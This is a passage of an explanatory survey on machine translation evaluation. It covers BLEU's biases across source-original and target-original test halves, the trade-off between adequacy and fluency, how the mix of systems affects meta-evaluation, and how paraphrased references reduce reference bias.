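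These systems differed in how much of the content they conveyed, and BLEU detects missing content because a missing name also breaks up several word sequences. The systems with back-translation, post-editing or tags differed from their baselines largely in style, and there BLEU on the source-original half was misleading. A researcher therefore needs to know how two systems differ before deciding whether the source-original score reflects adequacy, which makes the score much less useful.

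BLEU on the target-original half has been more reliable. Back-translation and post-editing of the baseline both raised it, and raters found the output more fluent in each case. The same changes usually raised adequacy too, so in these experiments the score is a fair indicator of fluency but doesn't measure fluency alone.

The formula explains why BLEU mixes the two qualities. Suppose that the reference is "The central bank raised interest rates on Thursday" and a system writes "Tuesday" instead. The output is perfectly fluent and wrong about the day. It matches seven of eight words, six of seven two-word sequences, five of six three-word sequences and four of five four-word sequences, so

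BLEU = (7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5)^(1/4) = (1/2)^(1/4) ≈ 0.84

A correct translation that begins with "On Thursday" and uses "lifted" would score much lower. BLEU is calculated the same way whether a journalist or a translator wrote the reference, so on either half it penalises some errors of meaning lightly and some good rewordings heavily.

BLEU's formula never uses the source text. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) explains that fluency is mostly a property of the output and can be judged from it alone, while adequacy is a relation between the output and the source. BLEU can reflect adequacy only through the reference, so its scores also depend on the translator's choices.

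### The halves contain different stories

A system's scores on the two halves also differ because the halves cover different subjects. For French to English, the target-original half consists of texts first written in English. A system trained on back-translated English news has more training data on the subjects of that half. It may score higher there because its training data included the names and topics, as well as because it produces more natural English.

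Wang and colleagues measured how much the vocabulary differs between source-original and target-original training data for Chinese and English. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of texts use every word equally often:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

Here p and q are the word frequencies in the two sets, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence was 0.015 for content words such as nouns and verbs and 0.0026 for function words, compared with at most 0.0001 between random halves of the same data. So the texts differed mainly in topic. The method probably overstates the role of topic, because the researchers sorted the data with language models trained on news in each language, and those models' scores depend on topic as well as style.

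Differences in content can also distort a language model's perplexity as a measure of fluency. For Chinese to English, the target-original system's output had a perplexity of 25.9, against 31.0 for the source-original system, which suggests that it was more fluent. When Wang and colleagues replaced the content words with their parts of speech, the figures were 13.4 and 14.2. Much of the apparent advantage came from the target-original system's tendency to leave out words such as "Bacheng", to which an English language model assigns a low probability.

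Edunov and colleagues proposed scoring only source-original sentences, using BLEU mainly for adequacy and the perplexity of a separate language model for fluency. On their own systems, back-translation lowered perplexity in all four directions, in line with the native speakers' preferences. The proposal avoids comparing two sets of stories, but a system can lower its perplexity by dropping unusual names, so the content of its output still needs to be checked.

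Changing the reference is another option. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) report in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* that heavily paraphrased references restored agreement between BLEU and human ratings for back-translated and post-edited output.

### Whether to keep the target-original half

Graham and colleagues recommended leaving target-original sentences out of test sets, while Freitag and colleagues, whose aims were different, wanted to keep both halves and score them separately. In a public ranking based on human ratings, the target-original half mostly adds easier and less realistic sentences, so there is little reason to keep it. But for a laboratory that relies on BLEU during development, that half can show improvements in wording that do not appear in source-original scores. Freitag and colleagues also warned against using the target-original half alone,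 because its translated source text may favour systems that translate word for word.

WMT chose to keep only source-original text, so most work on large language models has had no occasion to compare the halves. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025), which adapts large language models to translation, tests only on source-original text to avoid the effects of translationese. It does not compare scores across the halves.

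Results from rerunning the old split on current models would be hard to interpret. The WMT sets of 2014 to 2018 have been public for years, and Li and colleagues found old WMT test sets in the data used to fine-tune translation models, so a model may have seen the references. Language models also learn from natural text in the target language, as back-translation systems did, but from far more of it, so BLEU on the source-original half would probably underrate them too.

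A more direct approach is to have annotators mark adequacy and fluency errors separately in the same outputs. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) does this with MQM annotations from WMT and finds that the two kinds of error often produce different system rankings, though in many cases the rankings agree. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) argues that some tension between accuracy and naturalness is inherent in translation.

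## Whether adequacy and fluency can be scored apart

Scoring adequacy and fluency separately works only if annotators can tell them apart, and researchers have disagreed since at least 2007 about whether they can. Systems that convey more of the meaning usually also produce more fluent sentences, so the two scores tend to rise together and a second score seems to add little. But a translator choosing between good versions of one sentence often has to give up a detail of meaning for a smoother phrase, or the reverse.

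### Why WMT stopped asking for two scores

WMT's early rounds used two five-point scales. On the adequacy scale, 5 meant the output conveyed all of the reference's meaning and 1 meant it conveyed none. The fluency scale ran from "flawless English" to "incomprehensible". *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) compared these scales with the simpler task of ranking up to five outputs from best to worst.

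| Task | Agreement between raters (kappa) | Agreement of raters with themselves (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency scale | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Adequacy scale | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Ranking sentences | 0.37 | 0.62 |

Ranking was also faster, taking 20 seconds per sentence compared with 26 for the two scales. Each person's fluency and adequacy scores correlated highly, so the researchers suggested that the distinction might be false and recommended ranking instead. WMT switched to ranking and later to a single direct assessment score.

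These results are stronger evidence against the scales than against the distinction between adequacy and fluency. Callison-Burch and colleagues noted that raters had no guidance on how to quantify meaning or how many grammatical errors separated one level from the next. The systems were also weak. One output began "Can the US their occupation sustained if it to the Iraqi people", which is neither adequate nor fluent, and a test set full of such sentences will produce a high correlation between the two scores. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) presents a protocol in which evaluators mark every error first and then give separate scores from 0 to 100, with a description of each score band.

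### Simpson's paradox

Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, argue that adequacy and fluency rise together across a whole corpus but trade off within a single sentence. Simpson's paradox occurs when a relationship in pooled data disappears or reverses once the data are split into groups. The invented scores below show how it can arise.

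| Source sentence | Translation | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 95 | 85 |
| Easy | 2 | 90 | 90 |
| Easy | 3 | 85 | 95 |
| Hard | 1 | 65 | 55 |
| Hard | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| Hard | 3 | 55 | 65 |

Within each sentence, every gain in adequacy comes with an equal loss of fluency, so the correlation between the two scores is −1. Across all six translations the correlation is +0.86, because translations of the easy sentence score higher on both.

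In one example from WMT, systems translated the sentence "I issued you a refund of the book" into German. One version used *gab* ("gave") and scored 23 out of 25 for adequacy and 25 for fluency. Another used the exact verb for "issued", but in a past tense that Germans mostly use in formal writing, and scored 25 for adequacy and 23 for fluency.

Lim and colleagues measured the two qualities in two ways. The first used human error annotations, with each score starting at 25 and losing points for each error. The second used a translation model's probabilities. They took p(x | y), the probability of recovering the source text x from the translation y, as adequacy, and p(y), the probability of the translation by itself, as fluency. By Bayes' rule,

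p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) × p(y)

A translator normally chooses among good translations, which all have a similarly high p(y | x). For a given source x, p(y | x) is proportional to the product p(x | y) p(y), so if that product is nearly constant, one factor has to fall when the other rises.

They tested this on three collections, each with about ten translations per source segment. The table gives the pooled correlations.

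| Collection | Source segments | Pooled correlation, model probabilities | Pooled correlation, human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation studies in 13 language pairs | 399 | 0.625 | not available |
| Russian learners' translations | 1,079 | 0.685 | −0.085 |
| WMT and TED talk translations with MQM annotations | 11,219 | 0.675 | 0.392 |

Within single segments, most correlations were negative in every collection and on both measures. Negative correlations were significantly more common than when the researchers shuffled the scores.

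The model-based pooled correlations probably exaggerate the paradox. Longer sentences get a lower total probability on both measures, so mixing short and long sentences is enough to produce a positive correlation. The human scores don't have this problem, and among them only the WMT collection shows a clear reversal. The two measures were also barely correlated on which segments had strong trade-offs (0.003 and 0.022). MQM annotators assign each error to one category, so if they label one awkward phrase a mistranslation and a similar one poor style, part of the trade-off in the scores will come from the labeling.

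*Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (Griebel and Underwood, 2026) studied 130,486 paragraphs from 106 novels. It measured fluency by how closely a paragraph's grammatical patterns resembled those of original English novels, and adequacy with CometKiwi, a reference-free version of COMET. Length mattered here too, with longer paragraphs scoring lower on both. The correlation between fluency and adequacy was −0.04 before controlling for length and −0.08 afterwards. It was −0.08 for human translations, −0.05 for Google Translate and +0.01 for TranslateGemma, a recent translation model. These correlations are very small, and Griebel and Underwood point out that CometKiwi may reward wording that stays close to the source.

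### The accuracy-naturalness trade-off

*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* gives a formal argument about whole systems. It treats a system as a probability distribution Q(y | x) over outputs y for each source text x, and defines accuracy as

A(Q) = −E[Δ(x, r, y)]

Here Δ measures how far the output is from the intended meaning, judged against the source text x, a reference r, or both. BLEU and COMET both count as accuracy metrics under this definition. Naturalness is a property of all the system's outputs taken together:

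N(Q) = −D(Q_Y, R_Y)

Q_Y is the distribution of the system's outputs over all source texts, R_Y is the distribution of natural text in the target language, and D is a statistical distance that is 0 only when the two are identical. A system is perfectly natural if nobody could reliably tell its outputs from original writing.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Accuracy and naturalness are different goals. A system that ignores its input and prints random newspaper sentences is perfectly natural and useless.
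2. A system with the best possible accuracy has some output distribution Q*_Y.
3. By definition, that system is perfectly natural only if Q*_Y equals R_Y.
4. Q*_Y depends on the source language and on the texts to translate. R_Y should not, because the standard for natural English should be the same whether the source is German or Japanese.
5. The two distributions could therefore match only by an unlikely coincidence, so the most accurate system will almost never be perfectly natural.

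The researchers then define the best accuracy available at a given level of naturalness n:

A(n) = max A(Q), over all systems Q with N(Q) ≥ n

They prove that A(n) never rises as n increases. If D is convex in its first argument, the curve is also concave, so each further equal gain in naturalness lowers accuracy by at least as much as the last.

The first result is close to automatic, since a stricter requirement can never improve the best achievable score. It also allows a flat curve, with no trade-off, so the case for a real trade-off depends on steps 4 and 5. These steps have two weaknesses. First, a sentence may have several equally accurate translations, and a system could choose among them to sound more natural without losing accuracy. Second, the distance D also includes differences of topic, so a reader could tell accurate translations of Chinese local news from English newspapers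 even if every sentence were perfectly fluent.

The researchers give the example of the German sentence *Meine Lehrerin ist nett*. "My teacher is nice" is natural but omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" is complete but odd. Whether the natural translation is inadequate depends on the standard. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* holds that evaluators should judge adequacy relative to what the target language can express, and by that standard the natural translation may lose little that matters.

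To estimate the curve, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash produce 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in WMT's 2024 test set. They scored accuracy with COMET or with chrF, which counts shared character sequences, and naturalness with a language model's probability. They then picked the best candidate under each of many weightings of the two scores. The curve sloped down and was concave, as the theorem predicts. However, picking the best weighted sum produces a curve of this shape from almost any set of candidates, so the useful finding is that the most accurate candidates were often not the most natural.

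In the human MQM annotations of the 2024 systems, adequacy and fluency similarly rose together among weaker systems but traded off among the best ones, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese. Part of this trade-off also results from the selection of systems, because the researchers looked at the outer edge of the plot, where no system beats another on both qualities. Unbabel's system, which was optimised for COMET, is stronger evidence. It led the automatic metrics, but human raters judged other systems better because its fluency suffered, although its adequacy was strong.

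### How the choice of systems favours some metrics

Researchers choose between automatic metrics by meta-evaluation, in which they score the same systems with a metric and with human annotators and check how well the two agree. One measure of agreement is pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the annotators. The human score is usually the total MQM penalty, roughly the sum of adequacy and fluency penalties.

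When systems differ a lot in adequacy and only a little in fluency, the total mostly follows adequacy, and metrics sensitive to adequacy look best. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, express this balance as

β = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_f²)

where σ_a² and σ_f² are the variances of the systems' adequacy and fluency penalties. A β of 0.5 means that the two vary equally. The table calculates β from the variances in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, and also gives the share of system pairs in which one system had better adequacy and the other had better fluency.

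| WMT test | Adequacy variance | Fluency variance | β | Pairs in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2023 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 26% |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 33% |
| English to German, 2024 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 28% |
| English to Spanish, 2024 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 29% |
| Japanese to Chinese, 2024 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 26% |

Adequacy varied more than fluency in every test. On average, ranking systems by adequacy penalties alone reproduced 96% of the pairwise orderings from the total, compared with 76% for fluency penalties alone. Part of the difference comes from the MQM rules, which may attach larger penalties to errors of meaning. The rest comes from which systems took part.

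To see how much the mix of systems matters, researchers in the 2025 study built artificial systems from the real outputs. For each segment, the first artificial system received the most adequate translation, the second received the next most adequate, and so on. They built a second set the same way using fluency, then ranked 13 metrics on the two sets combined. CometKiwi 22 XXL fell from first place to seventh, and its pairwise accuracy fell from 0.889 to 0.805. A version of MetricX that the researchers had trained rose from seventh to third, although its accuracy also fell, from 0.862 to 0.833. On the original pairs where adequacy and fluency conflicted, CometKiwi 22 XXL had agreed with adequacy 78% of the time, BLEU 71% and this MetricX 58%.

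Shayegh and Kazemi object that artificial systems are unrealistic. They also argue that nobody knows the true mix of translation systems, so nobody can say which balance is unbiased. They instead keep the real systems and give each one a weight w_k, with the weights adding up to 1. Their algorithm finds the most even weights that reach a chosen β, meaning those with the smallest Σ w_k². They use 1 / Σ w_k² as the effective number of systems. With three systems weighted ½, ¼ and ¼, for example, it is about 2.7. A low number means that a few systems dominate the result.

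This works because the weighted variance of any set of scores x equals a sum over pairs of systems:

σ²(x; w) = Σ_{k<l} w_k w_l (x_k − x_l)²

So β is adequacy's share of the squared gaps between systems, and those gaps are what a meta-evaluation compares.

Shayegh and Kazemi tested the method on 11 MQM datasets. On the 2023 Chinese-to-English data, versions of MetricX and xCOMET swapped ranks repeatedly as β changed, while their order was largely stable on the 2024 English-to-German data. The researchers chose these two datasets to show the contrast, so the results do not indicate how often rankings change. On Japanese to Chinese, the translation systems balanced adequacy and fluency so similarly that no reasonable weights could move β far. Even with β fixed, metric rankings still depended on which systems were included, so the balance of adequacy and fluency explains only part of the instability.

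### Two scores or one

Any single score weights adequacy against fluency, even if nobody chose the weighting. Suppose system A scores 90 for adequacy and 80 for fluency, and system B scores 84 and 90. With equal weights, B wins by 87 to 85. If adequacy counts for 70%, A wins by 87 to 85.8. The order flips when adequacy's weight passes 62.5%. In MQM, the penalties set the weighting, and they can be as low as 0.1 points for a minor punctuation error. Organisers who publish one number should therefore state how they weighted it, and researchers who recommend a metric should report the balance of adequacy and fluency in the systems they tested it on.

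The case for one score is practical, since a ranking needs a single order, two scores take longer to collect, and the same system was better on both in about 70% of the pairs above. Designers can also choose openly what a single score emphasizes. Slator's *Meta Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* describes XSTS, a human rating scale that researchers at Meta deliberately focused on meaning to make scores more consistent across language pairs. In *Fluency, adequacy, or HTER?*, Snover, Madnani and colleagues (2009) had already used a tunable automatic metric to explore different human judgments.

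The case for separate scores is that users have different needs. A lawyer reading a contract will usually care more about adequacy, while a reader of a novel may accept small departures from the source for better prose. Separate scores also show which quality a change to a system has improved. In *Length-Adaptive Decoding for Masked Diffusion Machine Translation* (2026), three experts compared a new method with a baseline on 100 Chinese-to-English translations. The new method gained 0.50 points in adequacy, which was significant, and 0.11 in fluency, which was not, a difference that a combined score would have hidden. From English to Chinese, it gained 0.18 on both.

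Where annotators already use MQM, researchers can score adequacy and fluency separately without extra annotation by adding up the penalties for each. The split still depends on how annotators classify errors. Shayegh and Kazemi left out the 2023 English-to-German data because annotators had filed many errors under "other". ESA does not record error types, so separate scores would require an extra rating. Lim and colleagues suggest adding a similar rating to direct assessment as a cheaper alternative to full MQM.

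## Reference bias in metrics that count shared words

Reference bias occurs when an output scores higher or lower than its quality warrants because of how closely it resembles one particular reference. Translators tend to follow the structure of the source text, so these errors add up in favour of systems that do the same. If every translator had different habits, the errors would mostly cancel out over a test set of 2,000 sentences.

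### Two correct translations of one headline

In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag and colleagues give two correct German translations of the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle." The typical translation, *Die Glocken von St. Martin verstummen, da Kirchen in Harlem Probleme haben*, keeps the English order. A linguist paraphrased it as *Die Probleme in Harlems Kirchen lassen die Glocken von St. Martin verstummen* ("The problems in Harlem's churches are silencing the bells of St. Martin").

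Suppose the typical translation is the reference. One system produces the same sentence with *weil* instead of *da* (both mean "because"), and another produces the paraphrase. Punctuation and capitalization don't count in the table. The BLEU column also includes the three-word and four-word sequences.

| Output | Shared words | Shared two-word sequences | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical translation with *weil* | 11 of 12 | 9 of 11 | 0.73 |
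| Paraphrase | 9 of 12 | 5 of 11 | 0.46 |

The paraphrase has most of the reference's words, but it puts the churches before the bells, so six of its two-word sequences do not occur in the reference. BLEU also counts a word no more often than it appears in the reference, so the second *die* adds nothing to the score. A freer paraphrase from the same paper, which means roughly that Harlem's churches are struggling and so the bells no longer ring, shares 8 of its 17 words and 6 of its 16 two-word sequences with the reference and scores 0.29.

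If the first paraphrase were the reference, the output with *weil* would score 0.46 instead of 0.73, even though its quality would be the same.

### Why references resemble one another

A translator who works phrase by phrase will usually keep the source word order wherever the target language's grammar allows it. Freitag and colleagues measured this by using a program to link each English word to its German counterpart, then averaging how far apart the linked words stood in their sentences. The average was 5.17 for WMT's reference and 5.27 for a translation they bought from another group of translators. For paraphrases of these two translations, it was 6.43 and 6.88. The two groups of translators worked independently but stayed about equally close to the English order.

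Systems trained on human translations learn the same order, so they match such references through stock phrases. The researchers listed the four-token sequences that Facebook's winning 2019 system most often shared with WMT's reference, counting punctuation marks as tokens. The German for ", he said." matched 28 times, and the German for "added that" eight times. Against the paraphrases, the most frequent matches depended on getting the content right. They included "Wheeling, West Virginia" and *Erdbeben der Stärke 7,5* ("7.5 magnitude earthquake"), which matched three times each.

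### The paraphrasing experiment

The main experiment used WMT's 2019 English-to-German test set, which had 1,997 source-original sentences and had been translated by 22 competing systems. Freitag and colleagues bought a second German translation from a professional service. Ten linguists divided the work and translated without dictionaries or machine translation, in a tool that blocked copying and pasting.

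Other linguists from the service then paraphrased both German translations. In a trial on 100 sentences, they changed little, and the metric scores hardly moved. The researchers therefore told them to paraphrase "as much as possible" by starting the sentence at a different point, using synonyms and changing the structure.

Raters compared each German version with the English source and scored its adequacy from 0 to 100, with three ratings per sentence. The researchers built composite references from the best-rated version of each sentence. The table shows the average adequacy of each reference and Kendall's τ between the ranking of the 22 systems by BLEU and their ranking by WMT's human raters.

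| Reference used for BLEU | Adequacy | τ |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's reference | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of WMT's reference | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Better-rated of the two translations | 92.8 | 0.78 |
| Better-rated of the two paraphrases | 89.1 | 0.78 |
| Best-rated of all four | 95.3 | 0.79 |

BLEU ranked the systems better with each paraphrase than with the translation it came from. The 22 systems form 231 pairs, so a τ of 0.72 means that BLEU put about 32 pairs in the wrong order, and 0.79 means about 24. The composite references' adequacy ratings are probably too high, because choosing the best of several noisy ratings favors ratings that are high by chance.

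The gain was larger among the best systems. A metric can get a high τ across all systems just by separating strong ones from weak ones, and WMT's reference was least reliable for the top systems. Among the seven systems that people rated highest, BLEU with WMT's reference ranked eight of the 21 pairs in the opposite order from the raters. Facebook's system, which the raters put first, came sixth of the seven with 43.6 BLEU. With the paraphrase of WMT's reference, BLEU reversed no pairs and put Facebook's system first.

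However, the composite of the two ordinary translations reversed only two of these pairs, so paraphrasing was not the only way to improve the order. Several of the seven pairs also had nearly identical human scores, such as 0.214 and 0.213, so their true order is uncertain.

Paraphrasing WMT's reference also raised τ for four of the five other metrics tested, while TER's τ stayed at 0.71. On the source-original half of the 2018 English-to-German test, a paraphrased reference raised BLEU's τ from 0.75 to 0.91.

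### Back-translated and post-edited output

Freitag and colleagues also tested the new references on back-translated and post-edited output, which BLEU tends to underrate when it uses ordinary references. They compared a system trained on parallel data alone with one that added post-editing and one that added back-translation. The first row gives the average human adequacy rating, and the other rows give BLEU.

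| Score | Parallel data only | With post-editing | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, WMT's reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, better-rated of the two translations | 35.0 | 32.1 | 34.9 |
| BLEU, best-rated of all four | 27.2 | 25.8 | 27.5 |
| BLEU, paraphrase of WMT's reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |
| BLEU, better-rated of the two paraphrases | 12.4 | 12.8 | 13.0 |

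Only scoring against references made up entirely of paraphrases ranked the three systems in the same order as the human raters did. The composite of the two translations had an adequacy rating of 92.8, but scoring against it still put the system that people liked least first. Freitag and colleagues suggest that lower BLEU scores may have led researchers to drop techniques that improved translation.

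The evidence for the paraphrases here is that both sets agree with the raters, though the gaps in the paraphrase rows are only 0.2 to 0.4 points.

### Why a more adequate reference did not give a more reliable score

A less accurate reference can be as good a standard of comparison as a more accurate one. Scoring against the paraphrase of WMT's reference, rated 81.8 for adequacy, ranked systems as well as scoring against the composite, rated 95.3.

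BLEU uses a reference only as a list of word sequences, so even an accurate reference, if it is literal, can give translations credit for stock phrases and English word order. Paraphrasing the reference may make some sentences slightly less accurate, but it removes most of these easy matches.

The ratings may also understate the quality of paraphrases. Freitag and colleagues suspected that raters find it easier to check a translation that has the same structure as the source. Evidence from the following year supports this. In one sample of ten English-to-German translations, WMT's raters ranked a paraphrased reference last, behind two ordinary human translations and seven machine translations. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators marked the errors in the same ten translations and placed the paraphrase third, behind the two ordinary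 human translations and ahead of all seven machine translations.

The accuracy of a reference does matter when the reference is poor. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2023), in *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, report a Chinese-to-English reference that ranked 12th of 16 translations in a human MQM evaluation. They replaced it with a synthetic reference made by taking, for each segment, the translation with the fewest penalty points, and every reference-based metric then agreed better with the annotators. For English to German, where the human reference was already the best translation, the same replacement cut the reference's error penalty from 2.96 to 0.87 points but barely changed how well the metrics agreed with annotators on single segments. Such a synthetic reference may also favour the systems that supplied its sentences.

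Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, found a similar limit for English to Czech. They had four references for part of WMT's 2020 news test, two from ordinary translation vendors, one from a high-quality vendor, and one from translation scholars who aimed for the best possible translation. The scholars' version was the most expensive, but metrics correlated best with human judgments when they used the high-quality vendor's version. The average τ of six metrics with human judgments of single segments was 0.154 with that version, 0.147 with the scholars' version and 0.129 with the weakest reference.

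Zouhar and Bojar explain that the scholars often restructured sentences to avoid translationese, so their wording matched literal machine output less often. In the German results, however, restructuring helped. The two studies checked the metrics differently. Restructuring removes matches from all systems, which leaves very little to count in a single segment but can still improve the ranking of whole systems over thousands of segments. Zouhar and Bojar expect the scholars' references to work better with the more fluent output of large language models.

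### Why several references did not help

BLEU was designed for use with several references. A word sequence counts as a match if it occurs in any of them, so a system has more chances to get credit for a correct wording. Yet in the experiment on the 22 systems, BLEU with both ordinary translations had a τ of 0.75, lower than with the second translation alone. The two paraphrases together gave 0.79, the same as the better one alone, and all four references together gave 0.75.

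The two ordinary translations are both fairly literal, so using them together mostly adds more literal wording. Adding a paraphrase to a literal reference has little effect because most of the word sequences that match the paraphrase also match the literal reference. In the headline example, the output with *weil* shares nine two-word sequences with the literal reference and five with the paraphrase. All five are among the nine, so adding the paraphrase doesn't change the score.

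Mathur, Wei and colleagues (2020) report a similar result in *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* for five translation directions that had two independent references. Scoring against both references rarely gave metrics a higher correlation with human scores than scoring against either one alone. The researchers suggest that extra references may help more when the translation systems are weak.

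Machine-made paraphrases have also had uneven results. *ParBLEU* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) added up to 100 paraphrases per reference. In the 2020 contest, BLEU with these paraphrases correlated better with human scores than ordinary BLEU for German to English (0.838 against 0.778) but worse for English to German (0.774 against 0.825).

Using several references helps when a metric scores single segments. Zouhar and Bojar scored each segment against four references separately and averaged the results, which raised the average τ from 0.154 with the best single reference to 0.166. In another test with references drawn at random, most of the gain came from the first seven.

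The difference probably comes from the kind of error involved. A single segment's score depends heavily on whether the translator happened to choose the same word as the system, and more references reduce this luck. Over a whole test set, the luck averages out even with one reference. Zouhar and Bojar cite a 2013 finding that one reference for 3,000 sentences can be about as reliable as six or seven references for 100 to 200 sentences. A habit shared by all the translators does not average out, however many the organisers hire. The extra references proposed in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023) therefore need to differ in style.

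### Tuning a system on paraphrased references

Researchers also use BLEU to decide how to build a system. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) rebuilt Facebook's winning 2019 English-to-German system twice, step by step. They made the decisions for one version using BLEU on WMT's ordinary 2018 references, and for the other using BLEU on paraphrased ones. They then tested both on the 2019 set. The table gives the BLEU scores at each step.

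| Step | BLEU, WMT's reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel data only | 40.9 | 12.1 |
| Filter out poor training pairs | 42.3 | 12.6 |
| Add back-translation | 39.4 | 13.1 |
| Fine-tune on news | 41.1 | 13.6 |
| Combine four models | 43.6 | 13.3 |
| Re-rank the combined models' output (version chosen by ordinary BLEU) | 45.0 | 13.4 |
| Re-rank the fine-tuned model's output (version chosen by paraphrased BLEU) | 39.8 | 13.7 |

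On these source-original sentences, adding back-translation lowered ordinary BLEU and raised paraphrased BLEU. Combining four models raised ordinary BLEU and lowered paraphrased BLEU. A combination favours wording that all the models agree on, and the researchers think this promotes common, literal phrases. They did not combine models in the version they chose using paraphrased BLEU.

In the last step, 23 models re-scored the 50 best candidates for each sentence, and the researchers tuned the weight of each model on the 2018 references. Twenty-one were translation models and two were German language models, one trained on original German news and the other on German machine-translated from English.

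Professional linguists then judged 1,000 sentences from each version. Ten of them rated quality from 0 to 6 while looking at the English source, and another ten chose the more fluent output without seeing the source.

| Measure | Chosen by ordinary BLEU | Chosen by paraphrased BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, WMT's reference | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Quality, 0 to 6 | 4.27 | 4.72 |
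| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

The version that scored 5.2 points lower on ordinary BLEU did significantly better on both human measures. For "You have to tip your cap", the version chosen using ordinary BLEU produced *Sie müssen Ihre Kappe kippen*, a word-for-word translation that makes little sense. The other produced *Man muss den Hut ziehen*, the equivalent German idiom. Its freer translations were sometimes wrong. In a sentence about support for "such a run", it translated "run" as *Ansturm* ("rush"), where the literal *Lauf* was correct.

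The result also held with a second set of paraphrases. The version chosen by ordinary BLEU scored higher against the second translation of the 2019 test, and the other version scored higher against the paraphrase of that translation.

The two versions differed in more than their references, though. The researchers tuned one on the full 2018 set and the other on only its source-original half. The target-original half has natural German references, which should have pushed the first version towards natural wording, so this difference probably narrowed the gap. Only one rater judged each sentence, but a gap this large over 1,000 sentences is unlikely to be due to chance.

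### Objections to paraphrased references

The most important check on the method was in WMT's 2020 contest, when the organisers had linguists paraphrase that year's English-to-German reference. Among the 11 machine systems left after they removed outliers, BLEU's correlation with the human scores was 0.825 with WMT's reference and 0.830 with the paraphrase. The previous year's improvement had almost disappeared. However, professional translators later ranked these systems quite differently from WMT's raters, so WMT's human scores may have been too unreliable for an improvement to show up.

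When Mathur and colleagues used one ordinary human translation as the reference, metrics that count shared words or characters ranked about ten machine systems above the other human translation. With the paraphrase as the reference, all but one of the reference-based metrics ranked both human translations above every machine. Ten professional linguists then re-rated one of the human translations and the two best systems, giving the human translation 84.1 points and the systems 74.7 and 73.7. This is the same order that the metrics gave with the paraphrase.

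Part of this result may be reference bias in another form. The linguists wrote the paraphrase from one of the two human translations, so it may still share wording with that translation. Most metrics ranked that translation above the other, while WMT's raters ranked it below. But the other translation had no such advantage and still ranked above the machine translations.

Paraphrases can also lose meaning. When professional translators annotated errors, they gave the 2020 paraphrase an average penalty of 1.41 points per segment, compared with 0.91 for the translation it came from and 2.02 for the best machine system. The accuracy part of the penalty, which covers errors of meaning, was 0.91 for the paraphrase and 0.58 for the original translation, but higher for every machine output.

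Cost is another obstacle, because an organiser has to pay for a translation and then for professionals to paraphrase it. Making two translations and two paraphrases, and rating them to select the best sentences, more than doubles that cost. For this reason Freitag and colleagues recommended a single paraphrased reference.

BLEU scores with paraphrased references are also hard to interpret. The seven best systems of 2019 ranged from 42.4 to 46.0 BLEU with WMT's reference and from 13.3 to 15.1 with the paraphrase. In the tuning study, a gain of 0.3 points with paraphrased references was statistically significant and went with a clear improvement in quality, though people used to ordinary BLEU would dismiss a gain that small. Anyone using paraphrased references has to learn a new scale and test differences for significance.

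The human paraphrases in these studies were all in German, for translations from English. German's flexible word order allows very different versions of a sentence, and a language with stricter word order may give paraphrasers less room. The tuning study left open whether its results would hold for other language pairs.

### How much researchers still rely on BLEU

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them, and 74.3% used no other metric and no human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020 that share was 82.1%. Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics in the same decade, but 89% of these never appeared in the papers except in those that introduced them.

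Marie and colleagues also give an example of the risk from WMT's 2020 Japanese-to-English contest. The NiuTrans system had a statistically significant lead of 1.1 BLEU points, but human raters ranked another system first. A significance test can show that a lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but not whether it comes from better translation or from likeness to the reference.

In WMT's 2023 metrics contest, BLEU ranked 28th of 32, with an average correlation of 0.696 against the winner's 0.825. The organisers reported that researchers were still reluctant to give BLEU up, partly because they believed they knew what a difference in BLEU meant. To test the common belief that two points is a noticeable improvement, the organisers estimated how large a BLEU gap gave an 80% chance of a significant difference in human scores. They found a gap of 2.2 points for Chinese to English, 3.5 for Hebrew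 to English and about 11 for English to German. The English-to-German estimate is uncertain because it was unstable when they left out individual systems.

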